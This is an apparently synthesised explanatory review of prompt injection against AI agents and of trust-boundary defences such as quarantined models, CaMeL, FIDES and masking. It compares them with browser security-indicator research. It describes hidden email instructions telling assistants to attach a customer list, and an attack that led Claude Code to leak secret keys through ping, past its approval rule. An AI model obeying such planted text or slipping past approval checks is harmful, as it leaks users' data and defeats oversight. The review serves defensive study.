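# Can the people who oversee AI agents understand their trust boundaries?

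## What is a trust boundary in an agent system?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. It acts with the authority of the user who set the task, but much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met. A trust boundary separates the content and components that are allowed to direct the agent's actions, such as the user's request, from those that are not, such as an email from outside. The overseer is the person who has to notice and stop the agent's mistakes. Whether the overseer understands where the boundary is and whether it actually stops untrusted content from directing the agent are separate questions.

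### How an agent reads

An agent works in a loop. *RAISED* (2026) describes each turn as either a tool call, which returns an observation such as a search result or an email, or a final answer. Before every turn, the surrounding software assembles the context, one long text containing the builder's standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of tools, the user's request, and all the actions and observations so far. The model reads the context and produces the next step, which is then added to it. Only the observations come from outside the trust boundary.

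A language model receives instructions and data in the same form, as text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing models with databases. A database engine executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, so a programmer can make sure that it never runs a customer's typed-in name as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Telephone networks once had a similar problem, because control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that the network was redesigned in the 1980s to give commands their own channel. Nobody has yet built a language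 model with a second channel that reliably does the same job.

Prompt injection exploits this with text, placed in untrusted content, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to talk a model out of its rules. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on real phishing emails that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. They contained an ordinary lure for the human reader and concealed text that could lead an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary.

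How often such attacks work depends heavily on who is attacking. On one early benchmark, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews, roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within fifteen attempts, on a benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. But when an automated attacker was trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 12.80% with additional detectors switched on. Anthropic considers that attacker harsher than real ones. In the runs without detectors, every success came through an older model that answers when a safety filter reroutes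 a request. That is a reasonable defence of the new model, but it is less reassuring for users, because they get whichever model answers. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say that robustness "remains far from solved".

An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in an email or on a web page, because many of them are legitimate. *RAISED* gives the example of a site that asks for a code it has just sent to the user's inbox. Wording does not reveal the bad ones either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with 8,400 emails in which otherwise matching messages differed only in whether one clause asserted authority. A commercial-grade detector scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If wording does not show which side of the trust boundary a message belongs on, a system has to go by where the message came from.

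### Three emails and a reply

Suppose the sales manager of a small firm asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email and draft any reply that is due. There are three messages. A colleague has moved Thursday's meeting. A long-standing client wants the current price list. A stranger offers cheap packaging and, below the offer, has added an instruction in white type on a white background for AI assistants to mark the message as urgent and attach the firm's customer list to the next reply. The assistant reads all three messages, writes a short summary, and drafts a reply to the client with a file attached.

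The manager's request and the system prompt are trusted. Content is untrusted if someone other than the user or the system's builder could have written it. This includes all three emails, not just the stranger's, which surprises people. The colleague is honest, but an attacker may have her password or may have forged her address. In Barracuda's sample, the sender and the recipient were the same mailbox. Calling an email untrusted describes who could have written it and does not accuse the sender.

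Trusted and untrusted material first mix in the context, where the model reads the request and the emails together. They mix again in the summary, which looks like the assistant's own work but consists almost entirely of what other people wrote. They are even harder to separate in the draft, because the attachment comes from the firm's files, the address and the reason for sending anything come from the client, and the model that picked the file had also read the stranger's hidden line.

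Quarantine means processing untrusted content where it cannot trigger actions. A model with no tools might read the emails and return only a summary, while the part of the system that attaches files has no access to them. This would prevent the hidden line from getting the customer list attached, but the word "urgent" could still appear in the summary because the quarantined model writes it from the emails.

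Provenance is the record of which sources an output was derived from. A system can carry it in a trust label, a tag that marks data as trusted or untrusted and stays attached to it. Labels work well in ordinary programs but badly in language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that when a model combines several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries all of their labels. The whole summary then counts as untrusted, including the true line about Thursday.

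The assistant is useless unless some untrusted material can cross the boundary. The client did ask for the price list, and the manager wants the client to have it. When she decides to act on that request, she endorses it, which means she treats a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Her endorsement doesn't cover anything else in the client's email or anything in the stranger's. She may not realise that she is making this decision when a button marked "Send" appears.

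### Enforced and instructed limits

An enforced limit is a restriction that program code applies whatever the language model does. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) is a developer's account of some of these limits in its own product, which connects AI assistants to a mail service. The developer removed certain tools altogether, so the model cannot use them whatever an email contains. The code also refuses some recipients depending on where their address appeared.

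An instructed limit exists only as a request to the model, such as "Never attach customer data" in the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues describe training a model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output, and this ranking is in effect an instructed limit too. Training makes the model much more likely to comply, but compliance still depends on the model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes such protection as "probabilistic at best". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reaches much the same view and argues that policy checks should sit outside the model.

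The assistant can look the same on screen whether code blocks it from sending email or its instructions merely tell it not to. The manager sees a summary, a draft with the right file, and perhaps a line saying that the assistant will not send anything without her approval. That line would read the same in either case. Watching the assistant behave well may not reveal the difference either. *CLAUDE.md rule vs PreToolUse hook* describes an informal test in which rulestack gave the coding agent Claude Code a rule against editing a certain folder, once as a line in its instructions and once as a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can block it. Both versions held in five trials out of five. That is weak evidence, because a rule that failed one time in ten would still pass all five trials about 59% of the time.

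Enforced limits can also fail, because they cover only what somebody wrote down. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` performs, all without breaking the approval rule.

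### What it takes to understand a boundary

"Does the user understand the boundary?" is too loose a question to test. It breaks into four that a researcher could put to someone, or watch them answer:

1. Does the person know that the boundary exists?
2. Can they tell which side of it a given item is on?
3. Can they predict what it will and will not prevent?
4. Do they act on what they know?

A person can pass any one of these and fail the next. The manager might know from the help page that the assistant is not supposed to take orders from emails, yet read "Urgent: packaging offer ends today" in the summary and mistake it for the assistant's own assessment. Her deputy might see that the urgency came from the stranger, but misunderstand what the product's quarantine of incoming mail prevents and conclude that anything in the summary has been checked. A third colleague might understand all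 of this and still, near the end of the day, approve the draft without opening the attachment.

Bell Main (2026), who has far more technical knowledge than the deputy, describes a similar mistake in *Claude Code deny rules*. She wrote a rule to keep her coding agent out of certain material. Her project was spread over two code repositories, and a misplaced dot made the rule protect the wrong one. She knew the rule existed but was wrong about what it covered.

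Asking people whether they feel able to spot trouble is a poor substitute for testing them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. Although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The study did not specifically measure knowledge of trust boundaries, so its figures bear only indirectly on the four questions, but they are a reason to be wary of surveys that measure only confidence. Good behaviour is not proof of understanding either. Someone who never lets an assistant attach anything will avoid the stranger's trap without having understood it.

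### Who is overseeing

The overseer may be an ordinary user, a developer or an operator, and each sees different parts of the system. The sales manager is an ordinary user. She sees the summary, the draft, the emails if she opens them, and any approval prompts the product shows her, which ask her to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. She normally sees neither the context nor the code, so she has little way of knowing whether a limit is enforced unless she is told.

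A developer can read and write the rules. Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions* says teams can keep permission settings alongside their code and share them with every developer in the organisation. A developer can therefore check whether a restriction is a setting or just a sentence in a file of instructions, although, as Bell Main found, someone can read a rule without knowing everything it covers. Even a developer's view depends on the mode the agent runs in. According to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode asks before most edits, shell commands and network access, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions instead of the person. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode.

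An operator runs an agent for other people, as the manager's IT department might. Operators set policy and can read logs of many users' tool calls, but they usually don't know the purpose of any one task. A log entry recording that the assistant attached a file to a reply looks the same whether the client or the stranger asked for the file.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts human failures along similar lines. A user may allow something harmful because she didn't understand the prompt, an administrator may write a policy that allows too much, and a developer may introduce a bug into the code that checks requests. A clearer prompt could be expected to fix only the user's error.

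### Why browsers and encryption are relevant

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people using a working agent can tell quarantined output from trusted output. But many studies have examined how people deal with older boundaries of the same general kind, to which the same four questions apply. A browser keeps one site's code away from another's and has to show its user, with a padlock or a full-page warning, when a connection is not what it seems. Encryption software protects messages invisibly, but the sender has to know whose key is whose. In both cases, researchers studied what ordinary people made of the protection after engineers had built it.

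The comparison is technically imperfect, since a browser can usually identify the address a script came from, while an agent's software often cannot trace an instruction to its source. Two other differences matter more for the overseer. First, the user has delegated the task. Li and colleagues argue that people meet an unsolicited email with some suspicion, whereas someone who has handed a job to an agent stops asking "Is this safe?" and asks "Is this done?" The manager set the assistant to work so that she would not have to read her email closely. Second, the agent itself writes much of what the user reads. A web page normally cannot change the padlock that the browser displays, but the summary the manager uses to judge the morning's messages comes from a model that has just read the stranger's message, including its hidden line.

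## How do agents keep untrusted content apart, and what does the user see of it?

Language models have no reliable separate channel for instructions, so designers have tried to build one around them with ordinary program code that controls which text each model reads. Much of this work goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), in which the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into one model that acts and another that reads untrusted content.

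### One model acts, another reads

The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools and handles anything a stranger could have written. Between them sits a controller, which is a conventional program. If the sales manager asks for a summary of the morning's email, the work goes like this:

1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
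2. The privileged model asks for the emails. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name, `$VAR1`, and the privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores what comes back as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display "Your email, summarised:" followed by `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the text.

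The hidden line never reaches the privileged model, but that model still needs to determine whether each message requires a reply. Willison therefore allows one exception. The privileged model can request a label of "needs a reply" or "needs none" from the quarantined model, because the controller can verify that the label is one of those two.

In step 4, the manager sees a single sentence. The privileged model wrote the opening words and a model that had just read the stranger's message wrote the rest, but nothing in Willison's example shows her where one ends and the other begins. He did warn that quarantined text could be used to encode the user's private data and trick her into pasting it into a website, in his example to see a funny picture of a monkey. He suggested using another model to warn of such tricks. He called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because of this danger and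 partly because it is so complicated to build. He also doubted that asking the user to approve each action would help much, since people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

### Following the data

Separating the two models protects the plan but not the values that go into it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how Debenedetti and colleagues found this gap in Willison's design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes, and anyone who can write in those notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then follows the intended plan but sends the document to the attacker.

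*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which others. To reply to the client, the program would fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract an address from it, and call the function that sends mail. The address is untrusted because it came from an untrusted email, so the system checks the policy attached to the sending function before it sends anything. It sends the reply if the user's policies already recognise the address, and can ask the user if they don't.

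Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, write in a passage quoted by Willison that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that user fatigue makes it hard to balance security against user experience. Willison explains that fatigued users have answered so many questions that they say yes to everything. He adds that, after two decades around application security, he still finds such policies hard to think through, so he is nervous about any design that needs end users to do it. The designers expected this burden and fatigue, but nobody has measured either on CaMeL's users.

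### Only as trusted as the least trusted input

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to every message, tool call and result.

Each item has an integrity label, T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality label, public or secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies CaMeL and FIDES as versions of Willison's pattern.

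When the system combines two pieces of data, it combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. For integrity, the result is trusted (T) only if both inputs are trusted, and otherwise it is untrusted (U): T ⊔ T = T, while T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U. A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, and a join merges these lists. Confidentiality labels can list the permitted readers, and a join keeps only the readers who appear on both lists.

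FIDES uses the labels to enforce two policies. It allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and all the values it uses are trusted. It allows information to go to a recipient only if that recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy alone would keep the firm's customer list out of a reply to the client, whatever the stranger's email contained.

The first policy causes more trouble. Here is the manager's morning with the label rule applied to an ordinary agent, which reads everything in one conversation:

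| Item | What it depends on | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Her own words | Trusted |
| The three emails | Whoever could have written them | Untrusted |
| The conversation so far | The request and the emails | Untrusted |
| The summary | The conversation | Untrusted |
| The price list, from the firm's own files | A file request that the model made after reading the emails | Untrusted |
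| The draft reply | The conversation and the price list | Untrusted |

The price list is labeled untrusted even though the firm wrote it and nobody has tampered with it. In FIDES, the result of a tool call inherits the label of the call, and the model chose this file after reading the stranger's message. The same message could have led it to pick the customer list. If the manager now asks the assistant to book a room for Thursday, her request is trusted, but the model reads it together with everything that came before. The booking therefore counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks it.

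This spread is sometimes called label explosion, or over-tainting. Suppose a product put an orange mark on everything untrusted. The summary, the price list and the draft would all be orange, even if the stranger had never written, because the colleague's and the client's emails are untrusted too. The manager could therefore learn nothing from the mark about the customer list. A list of possible writers under each sentence would be a little more useful with three emails, but with forty it would run to forty names.

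Costa and colleagues' tests indirectly show how far labels spread. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With no attacks present, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the policies and 37.5% with them. On Slack, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. It did not fall on travel tasks, because the policies let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. These figures measure task completion rather than the number of orange marks, but tasks fail largely because labels have reached the actions they need.

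FIDES limits the spread by borrowing Willison's variables. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation, the system replaces it with a variable name, so the conversation stays trusted and the room booking can go ahead. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 47.6% of the Slack tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 20.0%. Labelling each field separately also helps, because mail servers can authenticate a sender's address even when nobody can vouch for the message. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a reply and regenerates it from only those. The sentence about Thursday could then be labelled with only the colleague's name, which a reader could use.

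The summary as a whole is still untrusted, because it is about the emails. The tests also had the advantage of a known set of attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but there is no list of attacks for the manager's inbox.

### Masking parts of a web page

A tool that delivers an email can label it, but a web page mixes the site's own buttons with reviews, comments and advertisements, and an agent has to look at the page before it can act. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the untrusted regions with placeholders before the agent sees them. The placeholders have captions such as "user comment" or "advertisement". If the agent needs to know what is behind one, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the type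 of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or an item from a fixed list.

On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, agents did about as well with the masking as without it, but at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no attack succeeded. The captions are meant for the agent, though a person could read them just as easily.

The word "trusted" means different things in different systems. Nikolić and colleagues assume that a site's owner is honest and trust whatever the owner can vouch for, so they trust a shop's own product description but not a customer's review. FIDES treats the result of a public web search as untrusted, regardless of who owns the site. A user who learned what "trusted" meant in one product could easily misunderstand it in another.

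Someone also has to draw the boundary between trusted and untrusted content correctly. When site owners supply no labels, Nikolić and colleagues have a model infer them from the page's structure, with the text removed. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, first mask the whole screen, then uncover only what their rules identify as trusted. A gap in the rules then hides some information from the agent instead of letting an attacker's text through.

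### Letting something across

FIDES can endorse untrusted data without involving a person, by restricting how much of it gets through. If the agent asks only whether any email requests a meeting, the answer is a single bit, which is too short to contain an instruction. A policy may therefore allow the agent to create a calendar entry based on that answer. Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to send an agent down the path an attacker wants. In the manager's case, a false "yes" to "Does this message need a reply?" would do that.

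An agent cannot answer some questions, such as "What new feature is this issue requesting?", with a bit, a number or a date. Nikolić and colleagues leave these cases to the user, who sees the extracted text and must approve it before the agent can read it. With this fallback, their agent completed as many GitLab tasks as an unprotected one. The guarantee then depends on the user refusing malicious text when shown it along with the task. The GitLab experiment measured only task completion and cost, so it offers no evidence that users would refuse.

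Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a prompt injection can be told apart from a sensible change of plan by where the text that prompted the change came from and how far the change goes. The manager needs both pieces of information to decide well. "Attach the price list to a reply to your client, who asked for it?" includes them, but "Allow the assistant to continue?" leaves them out.

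Seip and colleagues try to avoid asking the user at all. Their system follows a principle called robust endorsement: a value must not influence the standard used to judge it. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. A component that has not seen the post works out the expected answer from trusted sources, and program code checks whether the two match. Asking a second model whether the name looks right would break the principle, because a cleverly written name could influence that model's answer. On one set of attack scenarios, the system completed 86.2% of tasks, against 18.5% for a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use, and no attack succeeded.

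By that standard, showing the manager some text and asking whether to trust it is a weak check too, because the text can be written to persuade her. A more robust check would be for her to state beforehand what she expects, perhaps "price lists, to existing clients only", and for code to compare the text with that. But automatic endorsement needs a trusted source that can settle the question. The client's wish for a price list this morning appears only in the client's email, which is untrusted, so unless she has set a rule in advance, she has to decide herself.

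### From the label to the screen

Most of these policies govern the agent's actions, and they usually do not count showing text to the user as an action. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as "inconsequential" and check labels only before tool calls, although they note that a stricter system could check replies too. Seip and colleagues also let the agent pass on to the user, without endorsement, values that it may not read itself.

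This makes sense to an engineer guarding the agent's tools, because text on a screen cannot attach a file. But the manager can act on what she reads. If the summary includes a claim that the packaging offer is urgent and a recommendation to send the supplier a list of customers, she may ask the assistant to send it. These designs trust what the user types, so the stranger's instruction would get past the quarantine as her request.

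Costa and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an email tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The manager would conclude that nothing needed her attention, though no policy on tool calls would have failed. They report no successful attacks with the policies on, but their count excludes several kinds of case that the benchmark had scored as successes, including attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Those attacks do no harm through the agent's tools, but they may matter a good deal to someone relying on the text.

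In the formal description of FIDES, the final reply still has its label when the system returns it, so a product built this way could show where the reply came from without any new tracking.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks each item it would show the user against a policy, much as it checks what goes into a tool. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and displaying something to the user is one of the six kinds of step a plan can contain. If an item fails the check, the system replaces it with a redaction marker and still shows the rest. Untrusted text remains untrusted after a quarantined model rewrites it, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

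Whoever configures the system would decide what the manager sees. If the policy admits only trusted text, she gets a redaction marker when she asks for a summary of her email. If it also admits untrusted text, she gets a summary that looks like anything else the assistant writes, as in Willison's design. The rule can only show an item or remove it, but she needs something in between, such as the same words labeled with the sender's name. The marker may also be hard to interpret, because an item can be redacted for being secret as well as for being untrusted.

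SPA's labels also last from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday containing an attacker's account number, and is told on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number is still labelled untrusted on Tuesday, which could be valuable to an overseer because the user may well have forgotten where the number came from.

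On AgentDojo, the label checks stopped about 53% of trials and cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. Planning everything in advance had already limited attackers to four successes in 949 attempts, and the checks prevented those four. Girrens and Wang caution that the benchmark hardly tests attacks that lie dormant between requests, where the checks might be more useful. Their experiments involved no human subjects, so how people would react to a redaction marker is unknown.

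### What products show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Eight of the papers proposed some form of trust labelling, but none of the production systems or plugins had it. By comparison, 15 of the production systems asked for approval while the agent was running, and 16 let people limit what the agent could access.

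The count of zero means that none of these products had documented trust labels that users could see. Wang and colleagues define trust labelling as a mechanism in which a person, or something a person has configured, marks data, tools, agents or channels with a level of trust, and the system carries the mark forward and uses it to control later decisions. They also require that users can see the labels, so they leave out Salesforce's agent platform, which labels data only internally. They worked from public documentation and acknowledge that companies may have undisclosed mechanisms. Products without visible labels may therefore still track where data came from.

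The closest thing they found is a scanner that reports a tool's risks before the user installs it. It might tell the manager's IT department that an email connector is risky, but it would not show that a sentence in her summary came from the stranger's message. Nikolić and colleagues also summarise Google's security design for agents in Chrome, which does separate content. A model isolated from web pages vets each action, and the agent does not see embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task, but neither measure labels the text the user reads.

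Nobody has shipped visible labels. Wang and colleagues doubt that user effort is the main obstacle, because designs that ask little of users have not reached products either. They suggest that people readily judge whether an action is risky but do not naturally think of data as trusted or untrusted. They may be right, but they ran no user studies, and the absence of products does not show what users would understand. The results for FIDES and SPA suggest a more ordinary explanation. Enforcing the labels blocks a lot of legitimate work, and a company could reject them for that reason, whether or not its customers would understand them.

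## Do people notice and understand browser security indicators and warnings?

Web browsers have shown something close to a trust label since the 1990s, when the early browser Netscape began to display a small lock on pages that arrived over an encrypted connection. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how people use, misread and ignore that lock.

The browser's lock icon is a security indicator, which shows a security state without interrupting the user, whereas an interruptive warning stops the task until the user responds. The lock depends on HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts the traffic between the browser and the site. HTTPS also checks the site's certificate, a file in which an outside organization confirms that whoever runs the site controls its web address. If the check succeeds, nobody on the network between the browser and the site can read or alter the page, but the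 page may still be fraudulent.

### Looking in the wrong place

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works* (2006), asked 22 university students and staff to say which of 19 websites were genuine. Seven were genuine, and twelve were phishing sites, imitations meant to trick people into handing over passwords or card numbers. Participants judged 11.6 sites correctly on average. The most successful fake was a copy of Bank of the West's home page at an address with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including one who had an account at the bank and expert knowledge of security.

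Five participants judged sites only by their content, such as logos, layout and working links, and never looked at the address bar or the rest of the browser's frame. They got the five lowest scores. Two people trusted the fake bank because of an animated bear, which one thought would take a lot of effort to copy. Looking for a lock did not always help, because some participants gave more weight to a lock inside the page, which anyone can put on a page they build, than to the one in the browser's frame. Participants were generally very confident in their answers, whether right or wrong.

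The participants also knew that some of the sites were fake and were trying to find them, so Dhamija and colleagues expected ordinary users to do worse. But the error rate of about 40% applies only to this set of sites, which included three fakes the researchers had built themselves using advanced tricks.

An agent's window is mostly content with little surrounding interface, so an attacker might fake a trust label inside the model's text, much as a phishing site fakes a padlock icon.

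Making the part of a web address that identifies the site's owner more prominent may not help much. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which a team at Google showed 1,180 people in the United States a picture of a Google login page whose address actually belonged to `tinyurl.com`, a link-shortening service. The team tried seven layouts of the address bar, six of them designed to draw attention to that part of the address. Overall, 85% of participants said the site was Google and 13% identified it correctly. None of the layouts significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant felt very comfortable because the address looked the way a Google address should.

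### When the sign is missing

A lock protects people only if they stop when it isn't there. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this with 67 customers of one bank, who logged in several times to look up details such as the date of their last statement. Of these, 28 used their own accounts and 39 played the part of a fictional customer. The researchers made each login look more suspicious than the one before:

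1. They removed the lock and the "https" from the browser.
2. They also removed a picture that each customer had chosen, which the bank told customers to check before entering a password. A notice said the feature was being upgraded.
3. They replaced the login page with a full-page warning copied from Internet Explorer 7, which advised against continuing.

In a study by Schechter and colleagues, all 63 participants whose behaviour could be confirmed entered their passwords when the browser's lock icon was missing. At the next login, 58 of 60 entered them without seeing their usual picture, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. Ignorance does not fully explain why people logged in without the lock, because three participants later mentioned the missing HTTPS indicators when explaining their reaction to another clue. The researchers caution that customers trained to look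 for a picture may pay less attention to the lock, so the lock result may not apply to sites that don't use pictures.

The banks' advice could also do harm. Several companies told customers that seeing their picture meant it was safe to log in. But an attacker relaying traffic between the customer and the bank could display the right picture. At least one participant dismissed the browser's full-page warning because his picture was there.

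Google later ran a much larger test on people who didn't know they were being tested. Chrome used to show a company's name beside the web address if the company had paid for an Extended Validation certificate, which requires proof of legal identity. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of installations in each group. On sites with these certificates, people submitted forms at a rate of 43.45% with the name visible and 43.49% without it. Thompson and colleagues also found no significant difference in downloads, time spent on pages or use of saved credit cards.

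The one clear change was that people who could see the name opened the site information panel behind it on 0.25% of page loads, against 0.02% for the others. They may have been curious, or clicked on a large target by accident. The experiment could not detect some kinds of caution, such as typing a throwaway password. It also changed only the name, as a near-perfect fake site would, and a missing name might matter more beside an obviously odd address.

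People notice security indicators more often when they are asked about security. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), showed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States a picture of an unfamiliar web shop and asked how trustworthy and secure it seemed. In explaining their answers, 44% mentioned the lock when it was there, and 26% mentioned its absence when it was missing. The share who said they would probably continue with an order fell from 74% with the lock to 50% without it. So some people can spot a missing lock when a question has already made them think about security. The bank customers and the Chrome users in the field were busy with something else, and losing the lock or the company name hardly affected what they did.

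The same could happen with an agent. The sales manager might see "from an outside sender" beside one line of her summary without noticing that the next line is missing the same label.

### What people think the padlock means

Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 people as they browsed (*Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, 2016). When they visited a suitable site, a browser extension asked them what the symbol beside the address meant. Nearly everyone asked about the green lock connected it with security. The symbol for an unencrypted page was a small white sheet of paper, and only 21% of those asked about it said something was not secure. About 9% took it for the site's own icon or for a sign that the site had none, and a few thought it meant the page was secure. The respondents were mostly men who had heard of the survey through technology websites, so the general public probably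 understood less.

The researchers then tested forty icons and several short phrases on thousands of other people and chose a green lock with the word "Secure". When respondents saw this indicator and a list of possible threats, including malware, 65% said that none applied. Encryption stops outsiders from tampering with a page on its way to the user, but it doesn't stop the site itself from sending malware. Felt and colleagues concluded that people read these indicators as signs of security in general rather than of a secure connection.

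The 2022 survey of Chrome users measured this misreading directly, by letting people choose as many meanings for the lock as they liked:

| What respondents thought the lock meant | Share |
|---|---|
| A secure connection and nothing else | 11% |
| A secure connection and other kinds of protection | 59% |
| Other kinds of protection, but not a secure connection | 30% |

Although only 11% understood the lock correctly, 70% included the right meaning among their answers. Most of them also chose other meanings, such as that the website was secure or that it was safe to enter data. A list of plausible options can lead people to tick meanings they would not have thought of themselves. Still, the extra meanings seem to have affected people's judgement. Among participants who mentioned the lock when assessing the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75%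 of those who understood it correctly.

On the four questions about understanding a boundary, many of these people knew the protection existed but could not predict what it would prevent. They thought a secure connection meant an honest site. An agent's user could make the same mistake about quarantine, which can stop the stranger's email from triggering a tool but cannot ensure that the offer of cheap packaging is genuine.

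### How Chrome gave up its padlock

The confusion mattered less when few sites had locks. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), which explains why Chrome was removing the lock. By then, nearly all phishing sites had locks too, and the FBI was advising people not to treat the lock as a sign that a site was safe.

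Chrome scaled back its security indicators in stages. It adopted the lock with the word "Secure" in 2016 and had dropped the word by version 69. O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that version 77 would move company names from the address bar to the panel that opened when the user clicked the lock. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* explains the reasons for the move. It acknowledges that no single study proved the names useless or beyond repair, but argues that the research as a whole counted against displaying them so prominently.

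In May 2023, Chrome's security team announced that it would replace the lock icon that September, in version 117. The team cited the 11% figure and said its earlier redesign had not corrected the misunderstanding. The new "tune" icon is commonly used for settings, and the team hoped nobody would take it as a sign of trustworthiness. The lock remained inside the panel, next to a description of the connection. On iPhones, where tapping the lock had never done anything, Chrome removed it altogether.

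There is little field evidence from after 2020. Google tested a neutral icon on Chrome users before making the change, and the Chromium Blog reports that users opened the site controls more often and expressed no confusion. The post gives no figures and does not report whether users got better at avoiding fraudulent sites. In one result from the 2022 survey, the lock did better: when asked where they would click for more information about the shop, 50% chose the lock and 40% chose the tune icon. This may be because people look for a lock when a question is about security, but find the new icon more inviting when they want to change a setting.

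Chrome still marks unencrypted pages as not secure. In a conference talk, Thompson and colleagues illustrated the reasoning with two dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". A driver is more likely to notice a warning light coming on than a reassuring one going out.

Marking only the exceptions may not work for agents. It works in browsers because unencrypted pages have become rare, but with agents, untrusted labels spread to nearly everything the manager reads. If a product marked only the trusted items instead, she would have to notice when a mark was missing, and she might think the mark meant the content was true.

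### Warnings that stop the user

A warning that blocks the page is hard to overlook, but people can still dismiss it. Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 participants a warning at the end of their sessions that the browser could not verify a site's certificate. Fifteen immediately clicked "OK" without reading it. Only one person could correctly explain the choice he had made, and another thought she had been asked about saving a password.

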